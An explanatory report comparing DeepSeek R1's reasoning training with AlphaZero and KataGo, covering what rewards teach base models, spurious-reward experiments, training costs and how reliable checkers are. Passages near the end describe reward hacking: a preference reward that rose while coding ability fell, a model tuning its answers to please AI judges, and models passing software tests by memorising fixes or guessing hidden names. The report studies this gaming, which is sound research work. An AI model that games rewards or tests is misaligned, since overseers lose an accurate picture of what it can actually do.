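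The best fully open model of 2025 was probably Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released that November with its pre-training text, later training data, code and weights. Its largest reasoning version, with 32 billion parameters, came within about one problem of R1 on AIME 2024. But it was trained on worked solutions from other reasoning models, including QwQ-32B, before its reinforcement learning began.

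Companies that published less provide better evidence of independence. The French company Mistral trained Magistral Medium by reinforcement learning on its own model, using a method close to R1-Zero's and no solutions from other reasoning models. In June 2025 it reported a score of about 74% on AIME 2024, two problems below R1. Mistral did not release the weights, so outsiders cannot verify its account of the training.

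Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5% on the day R1 came out, so it can't have learned from R1's published solutions. Qwen's QwQ-32B reached 79.5% in March 2025 and is the same size as Open-Reasoner-Zero's model, so size alone can't explain why the open projects stayed at 50%. Qwen had a better recipe, better problems or useful worked examples, but it hasn't published enough for anyone to tell which.

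These results support part of the hypothesis. With a checkable reward, several groups got the method working within weeks, and small teams did so with a few thousand problems. But a checkable reward alone did not bring an open project to the leader's level, although it had in Go. Knowing what the reward adds to a base model, and what the base model must already be able to do, would help explain why the same method gave 33% on one model and 78% on another.

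## Does the reward teach reasoning or draw it out of the base model?

Most of the evidence suggests the reward draws out abilities the base model already has and makes them far more reliable. In small controlled experiments, the reward has also taught models to combine familiar steps into solutions they could not find before. Both effects require a base model that sometimes succeeds, so another lab with only DeepSeek's algorithm and a program to check answers could not have reproduced R1.

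### Why the starting score matters

AlphaZero could learn from random games of Go because each had a winner, but GRPO learns nothing about accuracy from a question when every answer is wrong. R1-Zero avoided this problem because its base model already solved 15.6% of the AIME 2024 problems. If a model has a chance p of answering correctly on each try, its chance of at least one right answer in 16 tries is:

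1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

The table applies this formula to three success rates, using R1-Zero's 32 questions per training step.

| Success rate per try | Chance of a right answer in 16 tries | Questions per step with a right answer | Tries needed for a 93% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.6% | 93% | about 30 | 16 |
| 1% | 15% | about 5 | 270 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | about 0.5 | 2,700 |

At 0.1%, the model gets one useful question every two steps. Sampling 2,700 answers per question would fix this, but the model would have to write about 170 times as much text.

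Blind guessing would also score about 0.1% on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A model with that score would get most of its rare rewards by luck, so training would have little real reasoning to reinforce.

Even the 93% figure is optimistic, because it assumes that every problem is equally hard. If a model always solved 15.6% of the problems and never solved the rest, no group would contain both right and wrong answers, and the model would learn nothing about accuracy.

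Real models fall somewhere in between. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems. It solved 9.9% of them on an average try. If it had had a 9.9% chance of solving each problem, 256 tries per problem would almost certainly have solved them all. With that many tries it solved only 67.2%, so about a third of the problems would have given it no reward.

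### Which base models respond to training

*DeepSeek-R1* advises other researchers to use "sufficiently large and expressive models", after DeepSeek's early failures with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. But other 7-billion-parameter models did improve. DeepSeek's own run on Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 43.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B after 27 hours on eight GPUs. Qwen had specialised both models in mathematics, so what a base model has learned seems to matter as well as its size.

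A base model's starting score is a poor guide to how far training can raise it. In the SimpleRL project, Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 16.7%, slightly above DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero. But R1-Zero finished almost 35 points above even the 43.3% result. The gap can't all be credited to R1-Zero's larger base model, because R1-Zero also trained for much longer.

Liu and colleagues also looked for the origin of R1-Zero's self-reflection. DeepSeek had described an "aha moment" during training, when the model began to stop and reconsider its working. Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had not been through this training, on 500 problems from the MATH dataset. They searched its answers for self-reflection using a list of keywords and a second language model, and found a fair amount. In one answer, the base model wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

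R1-Zero reflected on its work more often than its base model did, so training seems to have amplified an existing habit. Liu and colleagues also found that R1-Zero's answers with self-reflection weren't necessarily more accurate. They suggest that its answers grew longer partly because GRPO penalises long wrong answers too lightly, a flaw the ByteDance team corrected. The growth in length is therefore weaker evidence of better reasoning than it first appears.

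All the base models Liu and colleagues tested could solve some problems within eight tries. The Qwen2.5 models did best, beating the much larger DeepSeek-V3-Base. This may help explain why so many replications started from Qwen.

However, Qwen's models may not be typical base models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests when given only the question, but 23.8% when the prompt also contained four worked examples. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen had pre-trained the model on questions joined to their answers. If so, the model had already received something like the worked-example training that R1-Zero-style training is supposed to skip.

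### What a base model can solve in many tries

If the reward only draws out existing ability, the base model should solve the same problems given enough tries. Yue and colleagues tested this by comparing base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, including the ByteDance team's model. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem and counted the problem as solved if any answer was right.

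The trained models did better on a single try, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of tries and then overtook them. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model had also solved 19 of those.

Yue and colleagues also followed one model through training on the 2,000 olympiad-level problems:

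| Training steps | Solved on an average try (%) | Solved at least once in 256 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 |

The success rate per try more than quadrupled, while the share of problems the model could solve at all fell by about three percentage points. Five other reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO, gave much the same result, so it does not seem specific to GRPO.

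Guessing may inflate the base models' scores when they get so many tries, but it probably doesn't explain the whole result. A program that picked random whole numbers from 0 to 999 would hit any given AIME answer within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer without working through them, which left 18, and read the solutions to the hardest ones. The base model had at least one valid solution to five of the six problems they could judge clearly. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

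The result's practical importance is easier to dispute. A model that finds the right answer once in 256 tries is useful only to someone who can tell which answer is right. For a user who can't, raising single-try accuracy from 9.9% to 42.5% is a large improvement, even if the model has learned nothing new.

The training was also much shorter than R1-Zero's. Its 450 steps used 1,024 answers each, or about 460,000 in total, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's 5.3 million. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the base model.

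They explain their findings by contrasting language models with AlphaGo Zero, which could keep finding new strategies. A language model has so many possible continuations that it needs pre-training to find any answers that earn a reward. But pre-training also limits exploration, because most answers unlike those the model already gives are nonsense and score zero. Distillation did not have this limit in their tests. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 solved clearly more problems than its base model, even with many tries, presumably because it learned approaches from R1's solutions that it would rarely have found itself.

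### Training with random and wrong rewards

Another way to find out what a reward contributes is to replace it with a useless one. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training it with GRPO for 300 steps. One reward was decided by a coin toss. Another rewarded only a particular wrong answer, chosen because the model often gave it. The researchers tested the trained models on AIME 2024 and on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from the MATH test.

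| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Gain on AIME 2024 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

The coin toss contained no information about mathematics, yet it produced almost three-quarters of the true reward's gain on MATH-500. Llama and OLMo models mostly did not improve or got worse under such rewards, so the effect depends heavily on the base model.

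Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code as it reasons, although it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training raised the share with code to about 90% or more, even when the reward was useless.

This habit can explain only part of the gain. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500. If it had used code in every answer and been right 60.9% of the time, it would have gained 11.5 points, about half of what the coin toss produced.

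Much of the rest may come from a starting score that was too low. Shao and colleagues tested the model with Qwen's official prompt. When Liu and colleagues gave the same untrained model only the questions, it scored 69.0%. Coin-toss training raised that score by 1.8 points, to 70.8%, while training with the true reward raised it by 9.5 points, to 78.5%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar complaint about this kind of research, arguing that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one given worked examples in its prompt.

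Memorised test problems are another possible explanation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It completed none of the problems on a test released in May 2025, after the model came out.

Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems it couldn't have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved it, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged it. They conclude that useless rewards had mainly helped Qwen recall answers it had memorised.

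In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues propose a different mechanism. When a coin toss decides the reward, the pushes towards and away from any kind of answer should cancel out over time. But GRPO's limit on probability changes lets tokens that are already likely gain more than unlikely ones. The pushes therefore don't fully cancel, and the model drifts towards what it already does most, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes writing code.

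In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both the memorisation and the drift explanations. They calculate that the drift is too small to be a useful learning signal, although it does make a model's answers less varied. They also report gains from random rewards in some Llama models, which the kind of memorisation seen in Qwen can't easily explain. Other researchers they cite found no consistent gain from random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 review of this research, the question is still open because the studies used different prompts, models and limits on GRPO's updates.

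Whichever explanation is right, some of the replications are now weaker evidence for the value of a checker. SimpleRL gained about 17 points on AIME 2024, but Shao and colleagues gained 10 with the same base model by giving rewards at random.

The true reward seems to have mattered on fresh problems. It had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, where the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. R1-Zero gained 62 points on AIME 2024, about six times the gain from the coin-toss reward, and the finished R1 did nearly as well on the 2025 exam. Better formatting and memorised answers may explain some of R1-Zero's early progress, but are very unlikely to explain most of it.

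### When training produces new abilities

Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model. Wu and colleagues report that correct rewards took the model past its original ceiling on their new arithmetic problems. Elsewhere in the paper, they treat success within 16 tries as a plausible ceiling. If they used that standard here too, the base model might still have caught up given the 256 or more tries that Yue and colleagues allowed.

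Longer training may also make a difference. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) cites ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), which brought large gains on synthetic reasoning tasks that its base models handled badly. It also cites an experiment in which trained models learned to combine functions in ways the base model couldn't.

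R1-Zero was still improving late in its run. Its accuracy jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer. Some of the jump may have come from letting the model finish solutions that the old limit cut off. By that step, R1-Zero had trained for many times longer than the runs Yue and colleagues followed.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue tried to settle the disagreement by training small models, with 100 million parameters, from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly which skills each base model had seen. They defined a problem's difficulty by its number of arithmetic operations. Pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations, and reinforcement learning then used problems from a chosen range. They counted an answer as right only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

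On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised the score on a single try but not the share solved within 128 tries, the same pattern Yue and colleagues had found. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could only sometimes solve, did raise the share solved within 128 tries. The gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations that the base model almost never got right, and the largest gain was 42 points. Training on problems that were much too easy or much too hard did not bring the same benefit.

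Both sides could therefore be right about different tasks. Contest mathematics is common on the web, so base models have already learned most of the methods, and reward training mainly makes the models more reliable. Reward training can add more on tasks where the base model has learned the individual steps but had few examples of them combined.

Making a model more reliable at steps it already knows can let it solve new problems. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 100-step solution about once in 37,000 tries, so it would almost certainly fail all of 1,024 tries. If training raises its accuracy to 98% per step, it will succeed about once in eight tries without having learned any new kind of step. Real models can also notice and correct mistakes, so the actual numbers would differ.

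The individual steps still had to come from pre-training. In a second experiment, the researchers put some problems in an unfamiliar setting, for example a school instead of a zoo. When these problems made up none of the pre-training data, or only 0.1%, reinforcement learning did not teach the models to solve them. When simple examples made up 1%, reinforcement learning taught the models to solve even the hardest problems.

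These were toy problems, and R1-Zero has about 6,700 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment. The 1% threshold is unlikely to hold exactly for real models. But the researchers knew what was in the pre-training data, unlike those who study Qwen and DeepSeek.

### What a follower without a strong base model could copy

A follower with a weak base model could still copy the checker, the training code and the general method. These would work on tasks the model sometimes gets right, as they did for TinyZero's number puzzles. They would not produce a model like R1, because on hard mathematics almost every group of answers would contain no correct one.

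The follower could first improve the base model by mid-training, which is further training on selected text before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues found that extra mathematical text raised the level that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model could reach with reinforcement learning. In the experiments with artificial word problems, a mix of mid-training and reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems, using the same amount of computing. Zhang and colleagues also cite work in which Llama models caught up with similar Qwen models after mid-training on reasoning data. The follower can therefore sometimes overcome a weak base model, but doing so takes suitable text and more computing.

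Distillation would be a quicker way to train a reasoning model, but before R1 no model at o1's level showed its full chain of thought. The simplest alternative is to download someone else's base model and train that. Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3-Base were both available by the time R1 came out, so most groups that copied R1-Zero's method didn't have to build their own. Their success shows that the last stage of training is easy to copy when the earlier stages are free. If companies stopped releasing strong base models, a follower would have to pay for pre-training too, whereas someone copying AlphaZero could always start from random weights.

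## Was the training as cheap as in Go?

R1's last stage of training took about as much computing as training a strong Go program, but pre-training its base model took far more. DeepSeek says that turning the base model into R1 cost $294,000. This took about 17 GPU-years, or 17 years of work for one GPU, the kind of chip that does most neural-network training. Pre-training the base model brings the total to about 320 GPU-years. Facebook used about 74 GPU-years for ELF OpenGo, and Wu used 1.4 for KataGo, both on slower chips than DeepSeek's.

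### DeepSeek's bill for R1

DeepSeek published its costs in the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*. It trained on H800s, a GPU that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the worked examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Further training for R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
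| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek used 512 GPUs for both training runs, so these hours are consistent with run times of about 198 and 80 hours.

The table's biggest omission is pre-training. Epoch AI calculated its cost from DeepSeek's report on V3, which gives about 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. For 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to 2.66 million GPU-hours, or $5.3 million at the same price, about 18 times the cost of everything in the table.

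Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had understated this figure, as some people suspected. Pre-training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so V3 needed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. To do that in the time DeepSeek reported, its chips had to run at about 23% of their top speed. Epoch AI considered this unspectacular and thought the cost was, if anything, high for a model of this design.

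The $294,000 also leaves out DeepSeek's experiments. The company gives no cost for its early trials on a smaller model, which used older A100 GPUs, or for its abandoned attempts at tree search and step-by-step rewards. It also gives no cost for training the distilled models or for salaries, including those of the people who checked worked examples. The final training runs can't have taken up most of the time between o1 and R1, so these costs could easily exceed the ones in the table.

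### Why the first estimate was too high

In January 2025, before DeepSeek had published any of this, Epoch AI estimated the cost of getting from V3 to R1 at about $1 million. It multiplied the number of training steps by the questions per step, the answers per question, the tokens per answer, the active parameters and the operations needed for each:

8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²³

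That is about a fifth of the arithmetic in V3's pre-training, which cost $5.3 million, so Epoch AI put the cost at about $1 million. This estimate covered only R1-Zero, but Epoch AI also used $1 million for the whole process because it thought the estimate was as likely to be too high as too low.

Epoch AI took its figures for questions and answers from DeepSeek's earlier mathematics model and warned that they were the largest source of uncertainty. DeepSeek actually used 32 questions per step and 16 answers to each, or 512 answers instead of 65,536, so the estimate for each step was too high by a factor of 128. Because DeepSeek ran more steps than Epoch AI assumed, the estimate for the whole run was too high by a smaller factor, about 98.

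With the correct numbers, however, the same formula gives only about $10,000 for R1-Zero, while DeepSeek reports $202,000. Something else therefore made the estimate too low by a factor of about 20. The most likely cause is the assumption that chips work as efficiently in reinforcement learning as in pre-training. Epoch AI had considered even a fivefold drop in efficiency unrealistic. If R1-Zero's answers averaged 4,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumed, DeepSeek's chips ran at a little over 1% of their top speed. If the answers were twice as long, the figure would be about 2%.

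The two errors largely cancelled, so the estimate was only 3.4 times too high. That was partly luck, which is a reason to distrust outside estimates of what closed reasoning models cost to train.

### What the Go programs used

A chip-year is one chip running for one year, or 8,760 hours. The table gives ranges where sources report different training times for the same program.

| Training | Chip | Chip-years |
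|---|---|---|
| KataGo | V100 GPU | 1.4 |
| R1, starting from V3's base model | H800 GPU | 17 |
| AlphaZero in Go | first-generation TPU | 41 (range 19 to 178) |
| ELF OpenGo | V100 GPU | 74 (range 49 to 82) |
| R1, including pre-training | H800 GPU | 320 |

AlphaZero's figure is the least certain. DeepMind generated games on 5,000 TPUs, which are Google chips designed for neural networks. Wu gives 41 TPU-years, which would mean about three days of training. But Silver and colleagues reported 34 hours, or 19 TPU-years, in their 2017 preprint. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), the journal version, reports 13 days, or 178 TPU-years. These appear to be different runs, since DeepMind used 64 newer TPUs to update the network in the first and 16 in the second.

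Sources disagree less about ELF. Wu counts 2,000 GPUs for 13 to 14 days, up to the point where Facebook took its final network. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), the project's paper, reports that the program was superhuman after 9 days, while Facebook AI Research's web page for the project, also titled *ELF OpenGo*, gives 15 days. Even the lowest figure was out of reach for most researchers. The paper calls AlphaZero's requirements "an unattainable level of compute for the majority of the research community".

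The chips in the table are too different for a precise comparison. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) says a first-generation TPU runs a network about as fast as a Titan V, a GPU from the same generation as the V100, but cautions that the designs aren't directly comparable. This allows a rough comparison of the three Go programs.

R1's last stage took fewer chip-years than ELF but probably used more computing power. This is true if one H800 does the work of more than about 4.4 V100s, which is likely because the H800 is much newer and can do several times as much arithmetic per second. R1's last stage was therefore cheap mainly because chips had improved since 2018, whereas KataGo was cheap because it needed less computation.

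### How KataGo cut the cost

KataGo overtook ELF after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, using about one-fiftieth of the computation. Wu also compared how many times each program ran its network during self-play, adjusting for network size. This rough measure removes most differences in hardware, and it also put KataGo's computation at about one-fiftieth of ELF's. By the same measure, KataGo was about 10 times as efficient as Leela Zero.

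To find out where the saving came from, Wu repeated about the first two days of training, removing a different component each time. The table shows how much longer KataGo took to reach the same strength without each one.

| Component | Times longer without it |
|---|---|
| Predicting who will own each point, and the final score | 1.65 |
| Summaries of the whole board inside the network | 1.60 |
| Extra information about Go | 1.55 |
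| A mixture of long and short searches | 1.37 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 |
| Testing unusual moves without learning the bad ones | 1.25 |

The most valuable idea was to get more feedback from each game. AlphaZero's network learns to judge positions only from who won, so a loss doesn't show which part of the board it misjudged. KataGo's network also learns to predict which player will own each of the 361 points at the end, and by how much the winner will win. If it predicts that a player will keep a corner and the opponent captures it, the error shows up in that corner. It still learns which moves are good from search, as AlphaZero's network does.

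Wu's mixture of searches deals with a conflict in AlphaZero's method. Long searches are best for training a network to choose moves, but playing many games is best for training it to predict the winner, because each game has only one result. KataGo therefore ran a long search on a quarter of its turns, chosen at random, and a short one on the rest. It trained only on the positions with long searches. At first the limits were 600 simulations for long searches and 100 for short ones, for an average of 225 per move. That allowed roughly 2.7 times as many games as running 600 simulations on every move.

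The summaries of the whole board help because the layers of a Go network mostly process small neighbourhoods. But a fight in one corner can depend on a threat in another, and a player who is ahead should prefer simpler moves everywhere. KataGo calculates averages and maximums across the board at several points in the network, so every part can use information about the whole position.

The random noise in AlphaZero's search sometimes turns up a good move that looks bad after one simulation, and the search then drops it. KataGo gives each unusual move it tries a minimum number of simulations. Most of these moves still turn out to be bad, so KataGo subtracts the extra simulations before training to keep the network from learning to play them.

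The extra information about Go includes how close groups of stones are to capture and whether a ladder, a capturing sequence that can run across the whole board, will work. AlphaZero did not use this kind of human knowledge. KataGo still started from random play and used no human games, and most of its reduction in compute came from other sources.

The six factors multiply to about 9.1, well short of 50. Wu thinks the true combined effect was larger, because several components were still becoming more useful when the two-day tests ended. He attributes some of the remaining difference to implementation. Starting with a small network probably helped too. By Wu's measure, running KataGo's first network took only about a twenty-fourth as much computation as running its last, and KataGo didn't switch to the full-size network until day 7.5.

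### Has reasoning training become as much cheaper?

No one has shown an equally clear saving at R1's level. Wu could show a 50-fold reduction in computing because KataGo beat ELF and he knew how much each had used. The 2025 replications of R1 mostly used less computing because they trained smaller models and reached lower scores.

The run by Liu and colleagues took 216 GPU-hours, about 1/680 of what DeepSeek used, but their model scored 36 points below R1 on AIME 2024. TinyZero used even less compute, but learned only number puzzles. These projects made it possible to study the method with little compute. Similarly, Wu reports that several people used his code to train a Go program to strong amateur level on a single GPU within days.

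The comparison is fairer among models with 32 billion parameters, where outsiders matched DeepSeek's own score. At that size, Open-Reasoner-Zero needed nearly twice as many answers as DeepSeek's run, so it saved nothing by that measure. The ByteDance team's changes to GRPO look more like KataGo's improvements, since they raised the score by 20 points, partly by replacing questions that gave no training signal. The changes made training more efficient, but a higher score can't be converted directly into GPU-hours saved.

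KataGo's best idea, training the network to predict who owns each point at the end of a game, has been hard to apply to reasoning models. In Go, the rules determine who owns every point, so the final position of each game provides this feedback automatically. The equivalent in mathematics would be feedback on each step of a solution, which DeepSeek tried and abandoned.

Better engineering may save more. If DeepSeek's chips really ran at 1 or 2% of their top speed, raising that to the 23% DeepSeek reached in pre-training would cut the chip time for the same run by a factor of 10 to 20, with no change to the algorithm. Some of that gap is probably unavoidable, because a model has to write an answer one token at a time but can process a whole text at once in pre-training.

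Distillation did save a lot of money. DeepSeek spent 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000, creating the examples for R1, and it used the same examples to train its distilled models. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model would cost another $3,000 to $4,000, assuming six operations per parameter for each token, two or three passes through the examples and the same efficiency as V3's pre-training. Even if fine-tuning was only half as efficient, the total would still be below $20,000, at most one-fifteenth of the cost of R1's last stage. The model scored about seven points lower than R1 on AIME 2024.

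That comes closest to KataGo's saving, but only someone who already has R1 can use it. KataGo did not train on ELF's games, so its cost covers everything needed to train a superhuman Go program from scratch.

Base models now take less computing to train, too. Epoch AI notes that Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much computing as V3 and performs significantly worse, and it attributes the difference mostly to V3's better design. That improvement is substantial, but far smaller than a fiftyfold saving.

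In Go, people used much of the computing they saved to train stronger programs. By the time of Wang, Gleave and colleagues' *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), training KataGo, the strongest open Go program, had taken more than 15,000 V100-equivalent GPU-days, about 29 times what it took to overtake ELF. That is 41 GPU-years, about as many chip-years as Wu had counted for AlphaZero. Companies have likewise put more computing into reinforcement learning since o1. The computing needed to match an old result can therefore fall while the computing needed to match the current leader rises.

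### Copying the last stage or the whole model

A follower's costs depend mostly on what it can download. The table uses a price of $2 per GPU-hour for every project so that their costs can be compared. V100s and H800s rent for different prices, so the Go figures are only rough estimates.

| Goal | What the follower downloads | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 | R1 and a Qwen base model | under $20,000 |
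| KataGo at the level that beat ELF | nothing | about $25,000 |
| R1's last stage | DeepSeek-V3-Base | $294,000 |
| ELF OpenGo | nothing | about $1.3 million |
| R1, including its base model | nothing | about $5.6 million |

These costs assume a final run that works the first time. A team repeating the work would also have to pay for failed runs, and for R1 it would need hundreds of GPUs at once, while KataGo never used more than 28.

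R1's last training stage cost more than KataGo but less than ELF, so its cost was comparable to that of Go self-play, and a university or a small company could plausibly afford it. The whole model cost over four times as much as ELF and more than 200 times as much as KataGo, which is more than most of the people who copied AlphaZero could afford.

OpenAI hasn't published what o1 cost to train, so we can't tell whether DeepSeek spent less. The prices the companies charged are a poor substitute. When R1 came out, DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens and OpenAI charged $60 for o1, but Epoch AI thinks most of that difference was OpenAI's profit margin. In Go, the first full copy, ELF, didn't clearly take less compute than the original. ELF took 74 GPU-years, and Wu's figure for AlphaZero is 41 TPU-years. The big reduction in compute came later, with KataGo.

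The checkable reward kept the last stage cheap, because DeepSeek could score 5.3 million answers without paying anyone to read them, but it did not reduce the cost of the base model. A lab with only the $294,000 and no base model to download could pre-train a model like V3 on about 0.8 trillion tokens, an eighteenth of what DeepSeek used, and would then have no money left for reinforcement learning.

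## Which capabilities have a checker as reliable as the rules of Go?

Outside games, few capabilities have a checker as reliable as the rules of Go. Proofs written in a formal language have an equally exact one, and checking numerical answers in mathematics is nearly as reliable. Tests for real software often reject correct work, and writing and advice have no dependable checker. Since 2025, AI companies have trained models to check ordinary written proofs and have bought simulated workplaces with graders, but these checkers and graders take far more human work to build than a list of correct answers.

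### Ranking tasks against Go

A program can use the rules of Go to generate endless new positions and score every finished game correctly in a fraction of a second. The rules also define what winning is, whereas software tests don't define success, because a program can pass them all and still not work. Wherever the check and the goal differ, training can produce reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task.

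The table ranks tasks by how reliably they can be checked. The last column gives scores from *DeepSeek-R1* for V3 and R1, which share a base model, so the difference between their scores roughly shows what reasoning training added.

| Task | How the check works | How it can fail | V3 and R1 scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | the rules score the final position | it doesn't | – |
| Formal proofs | a program checks every step | the formal statement may not match the problem | – |
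| Numerical mathematics | a program compares the answer with a known one | bad reasoning can reach the right answer | 39.2 and 79.8 (AIME 2024) |
| Contest programming | a program runs hidden tests | the tests can miss a bug | 36.2 and 65.9 (LiveCodeBench) |
| Multiple-choice science | a program compares the chosen option | guesses are often right | 59.1 and 71.5 (GPQA Diamond) |
| Software engineering | a program runs the project's tests | the tests are slow and can reject correct fixes | 42.0 and 49.2 (SWE-bench Verified) |
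| Written proofs | an expert or a trained model reads them | the reader can miss a gap | – |
| Writing and advice | a person or model picks the better answer | the judge's taste replaces quality | 70.0 and 87.6 (AlpacaEval 2.0) |

The order in the middle is debatable. Written proofs rank below software engineering because DeepSeek trained R1 on some bug-fixing problems but left out proofs, which it considered too hard to check.

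Even for contest programming, DeepSeek had to build its own checker. The contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder don't publish their tests, so DeepSeek made new ones for the 7,655 problems it collected from them for R1's worked examples. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs that generated test inputs. DeepSeek then threw out any test that known correct solutions failed, and selected tests that caught known wrong ones. This method only works for problems that already have many submitted solutions, both right and wrong.

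Reasoning training added 41 points on AIME, 30 on LiveCodeBench, 12 on GPQA Diamond and 7 on SWE-bench Verified. This fits the idea that training improves a model more when the checker is more reliable. But slow tests also limited R1's training on software engineering, so a checker's speed may matter as much as its accuracy. The 18-point gain on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended requests, doesn't fit the pattern, though it is also the hardest of these gains to trust.

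### Rewards based on a model's opinion

To train R1 to be helpful, DeepSeek built a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a judge would prefer. The judge was DeepSeek-V3. It compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order because such judges can favour whichever comes first. DeepSeek kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1 on average, and made sure the preferred answers were about as long as the rejected ones. This left 66,000 pairs for training.

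Despite these precautions, DeepSeek used the preference reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning. It had found that longer training with this reward could lead to reward hacking. In one experiment, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces problems fell. The reward model had flaws, and training reinforced responses that exploited them. A Go program can't improve its results this way, because the rules have no scoring errors to exploit.

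In that final round, R1's AlpacaEval score rose from 62.1% to 87.6%. But the judge in that test is also a language model, a version of GPT-4, and DeepSeek's own judge used a prompt from a similar test, Arena-Hard. Some of the gain may therefore come from R1 learning to write answers that AI judges score highly. R1 also tied for first place early on in Chatbot Arena, where people vote, which suggests that some of the improvement was real.

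DeepSeek had more success when it used models as judges more narrowly, only to check whether an answer matched a known correct one. This works well when the correct answer is a phrase or a sentence, but not for an essay, which has no single correct version to compare with.

### Mistakes in software tests

SWE-bench Verified shows how unreliable software tests can be even after careful review. It contains 500 problems, each taken from an issue that the developers of an open-source Python project had already resolved. The model gets a description of the issue and the old code. The checker then runs tests that the model can't see, some to test the fix and others to check that nothing else broke.

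OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping the best 500. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many of the remaining problems were faulty. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that o3, one of OpenAI's later reasoning models, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in at least 82 of them (59.4%).

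In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one way of writing the fix. One task is to add support for type hints, which are notes about what kind of data a variable holds, to a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", but the description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails with an import error. In another 26, the tests were too wide. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also check fixes for two other bugs. The last seven had other faults.

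OpenAI picked problems that a strong model often failed, where bad tests are most likely, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 82 of the 500, or 16%, would still be flawed. The true share could be higher. Tests can also be too weak and accept a wrong fix, and an audit of failures would mostly miss those tests because the problems would look solved.

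These flaws would do more damage in training than in a benchmark. If a test is too narrow, a correct fix gets no reward, and GRPO makes the model less likely to produce it. If attempts pass only when they guess the hidden name, the model learns to guess names. DeepSeek built R1's bug-fixing problems from GitHub issues and unit tests, much as SWE-bench does, so some of them probably had similar faults.

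A model can also pass the tests because the answer was in its training data. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. Its chain of thought for one problem included a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't clearly ask for, along with roughly which software release had introduced it. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce a fix or details of a description from memory for at least some problems.

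Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later found that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken, according to NeuronFeed, a news aggregator.

### Checking proofs

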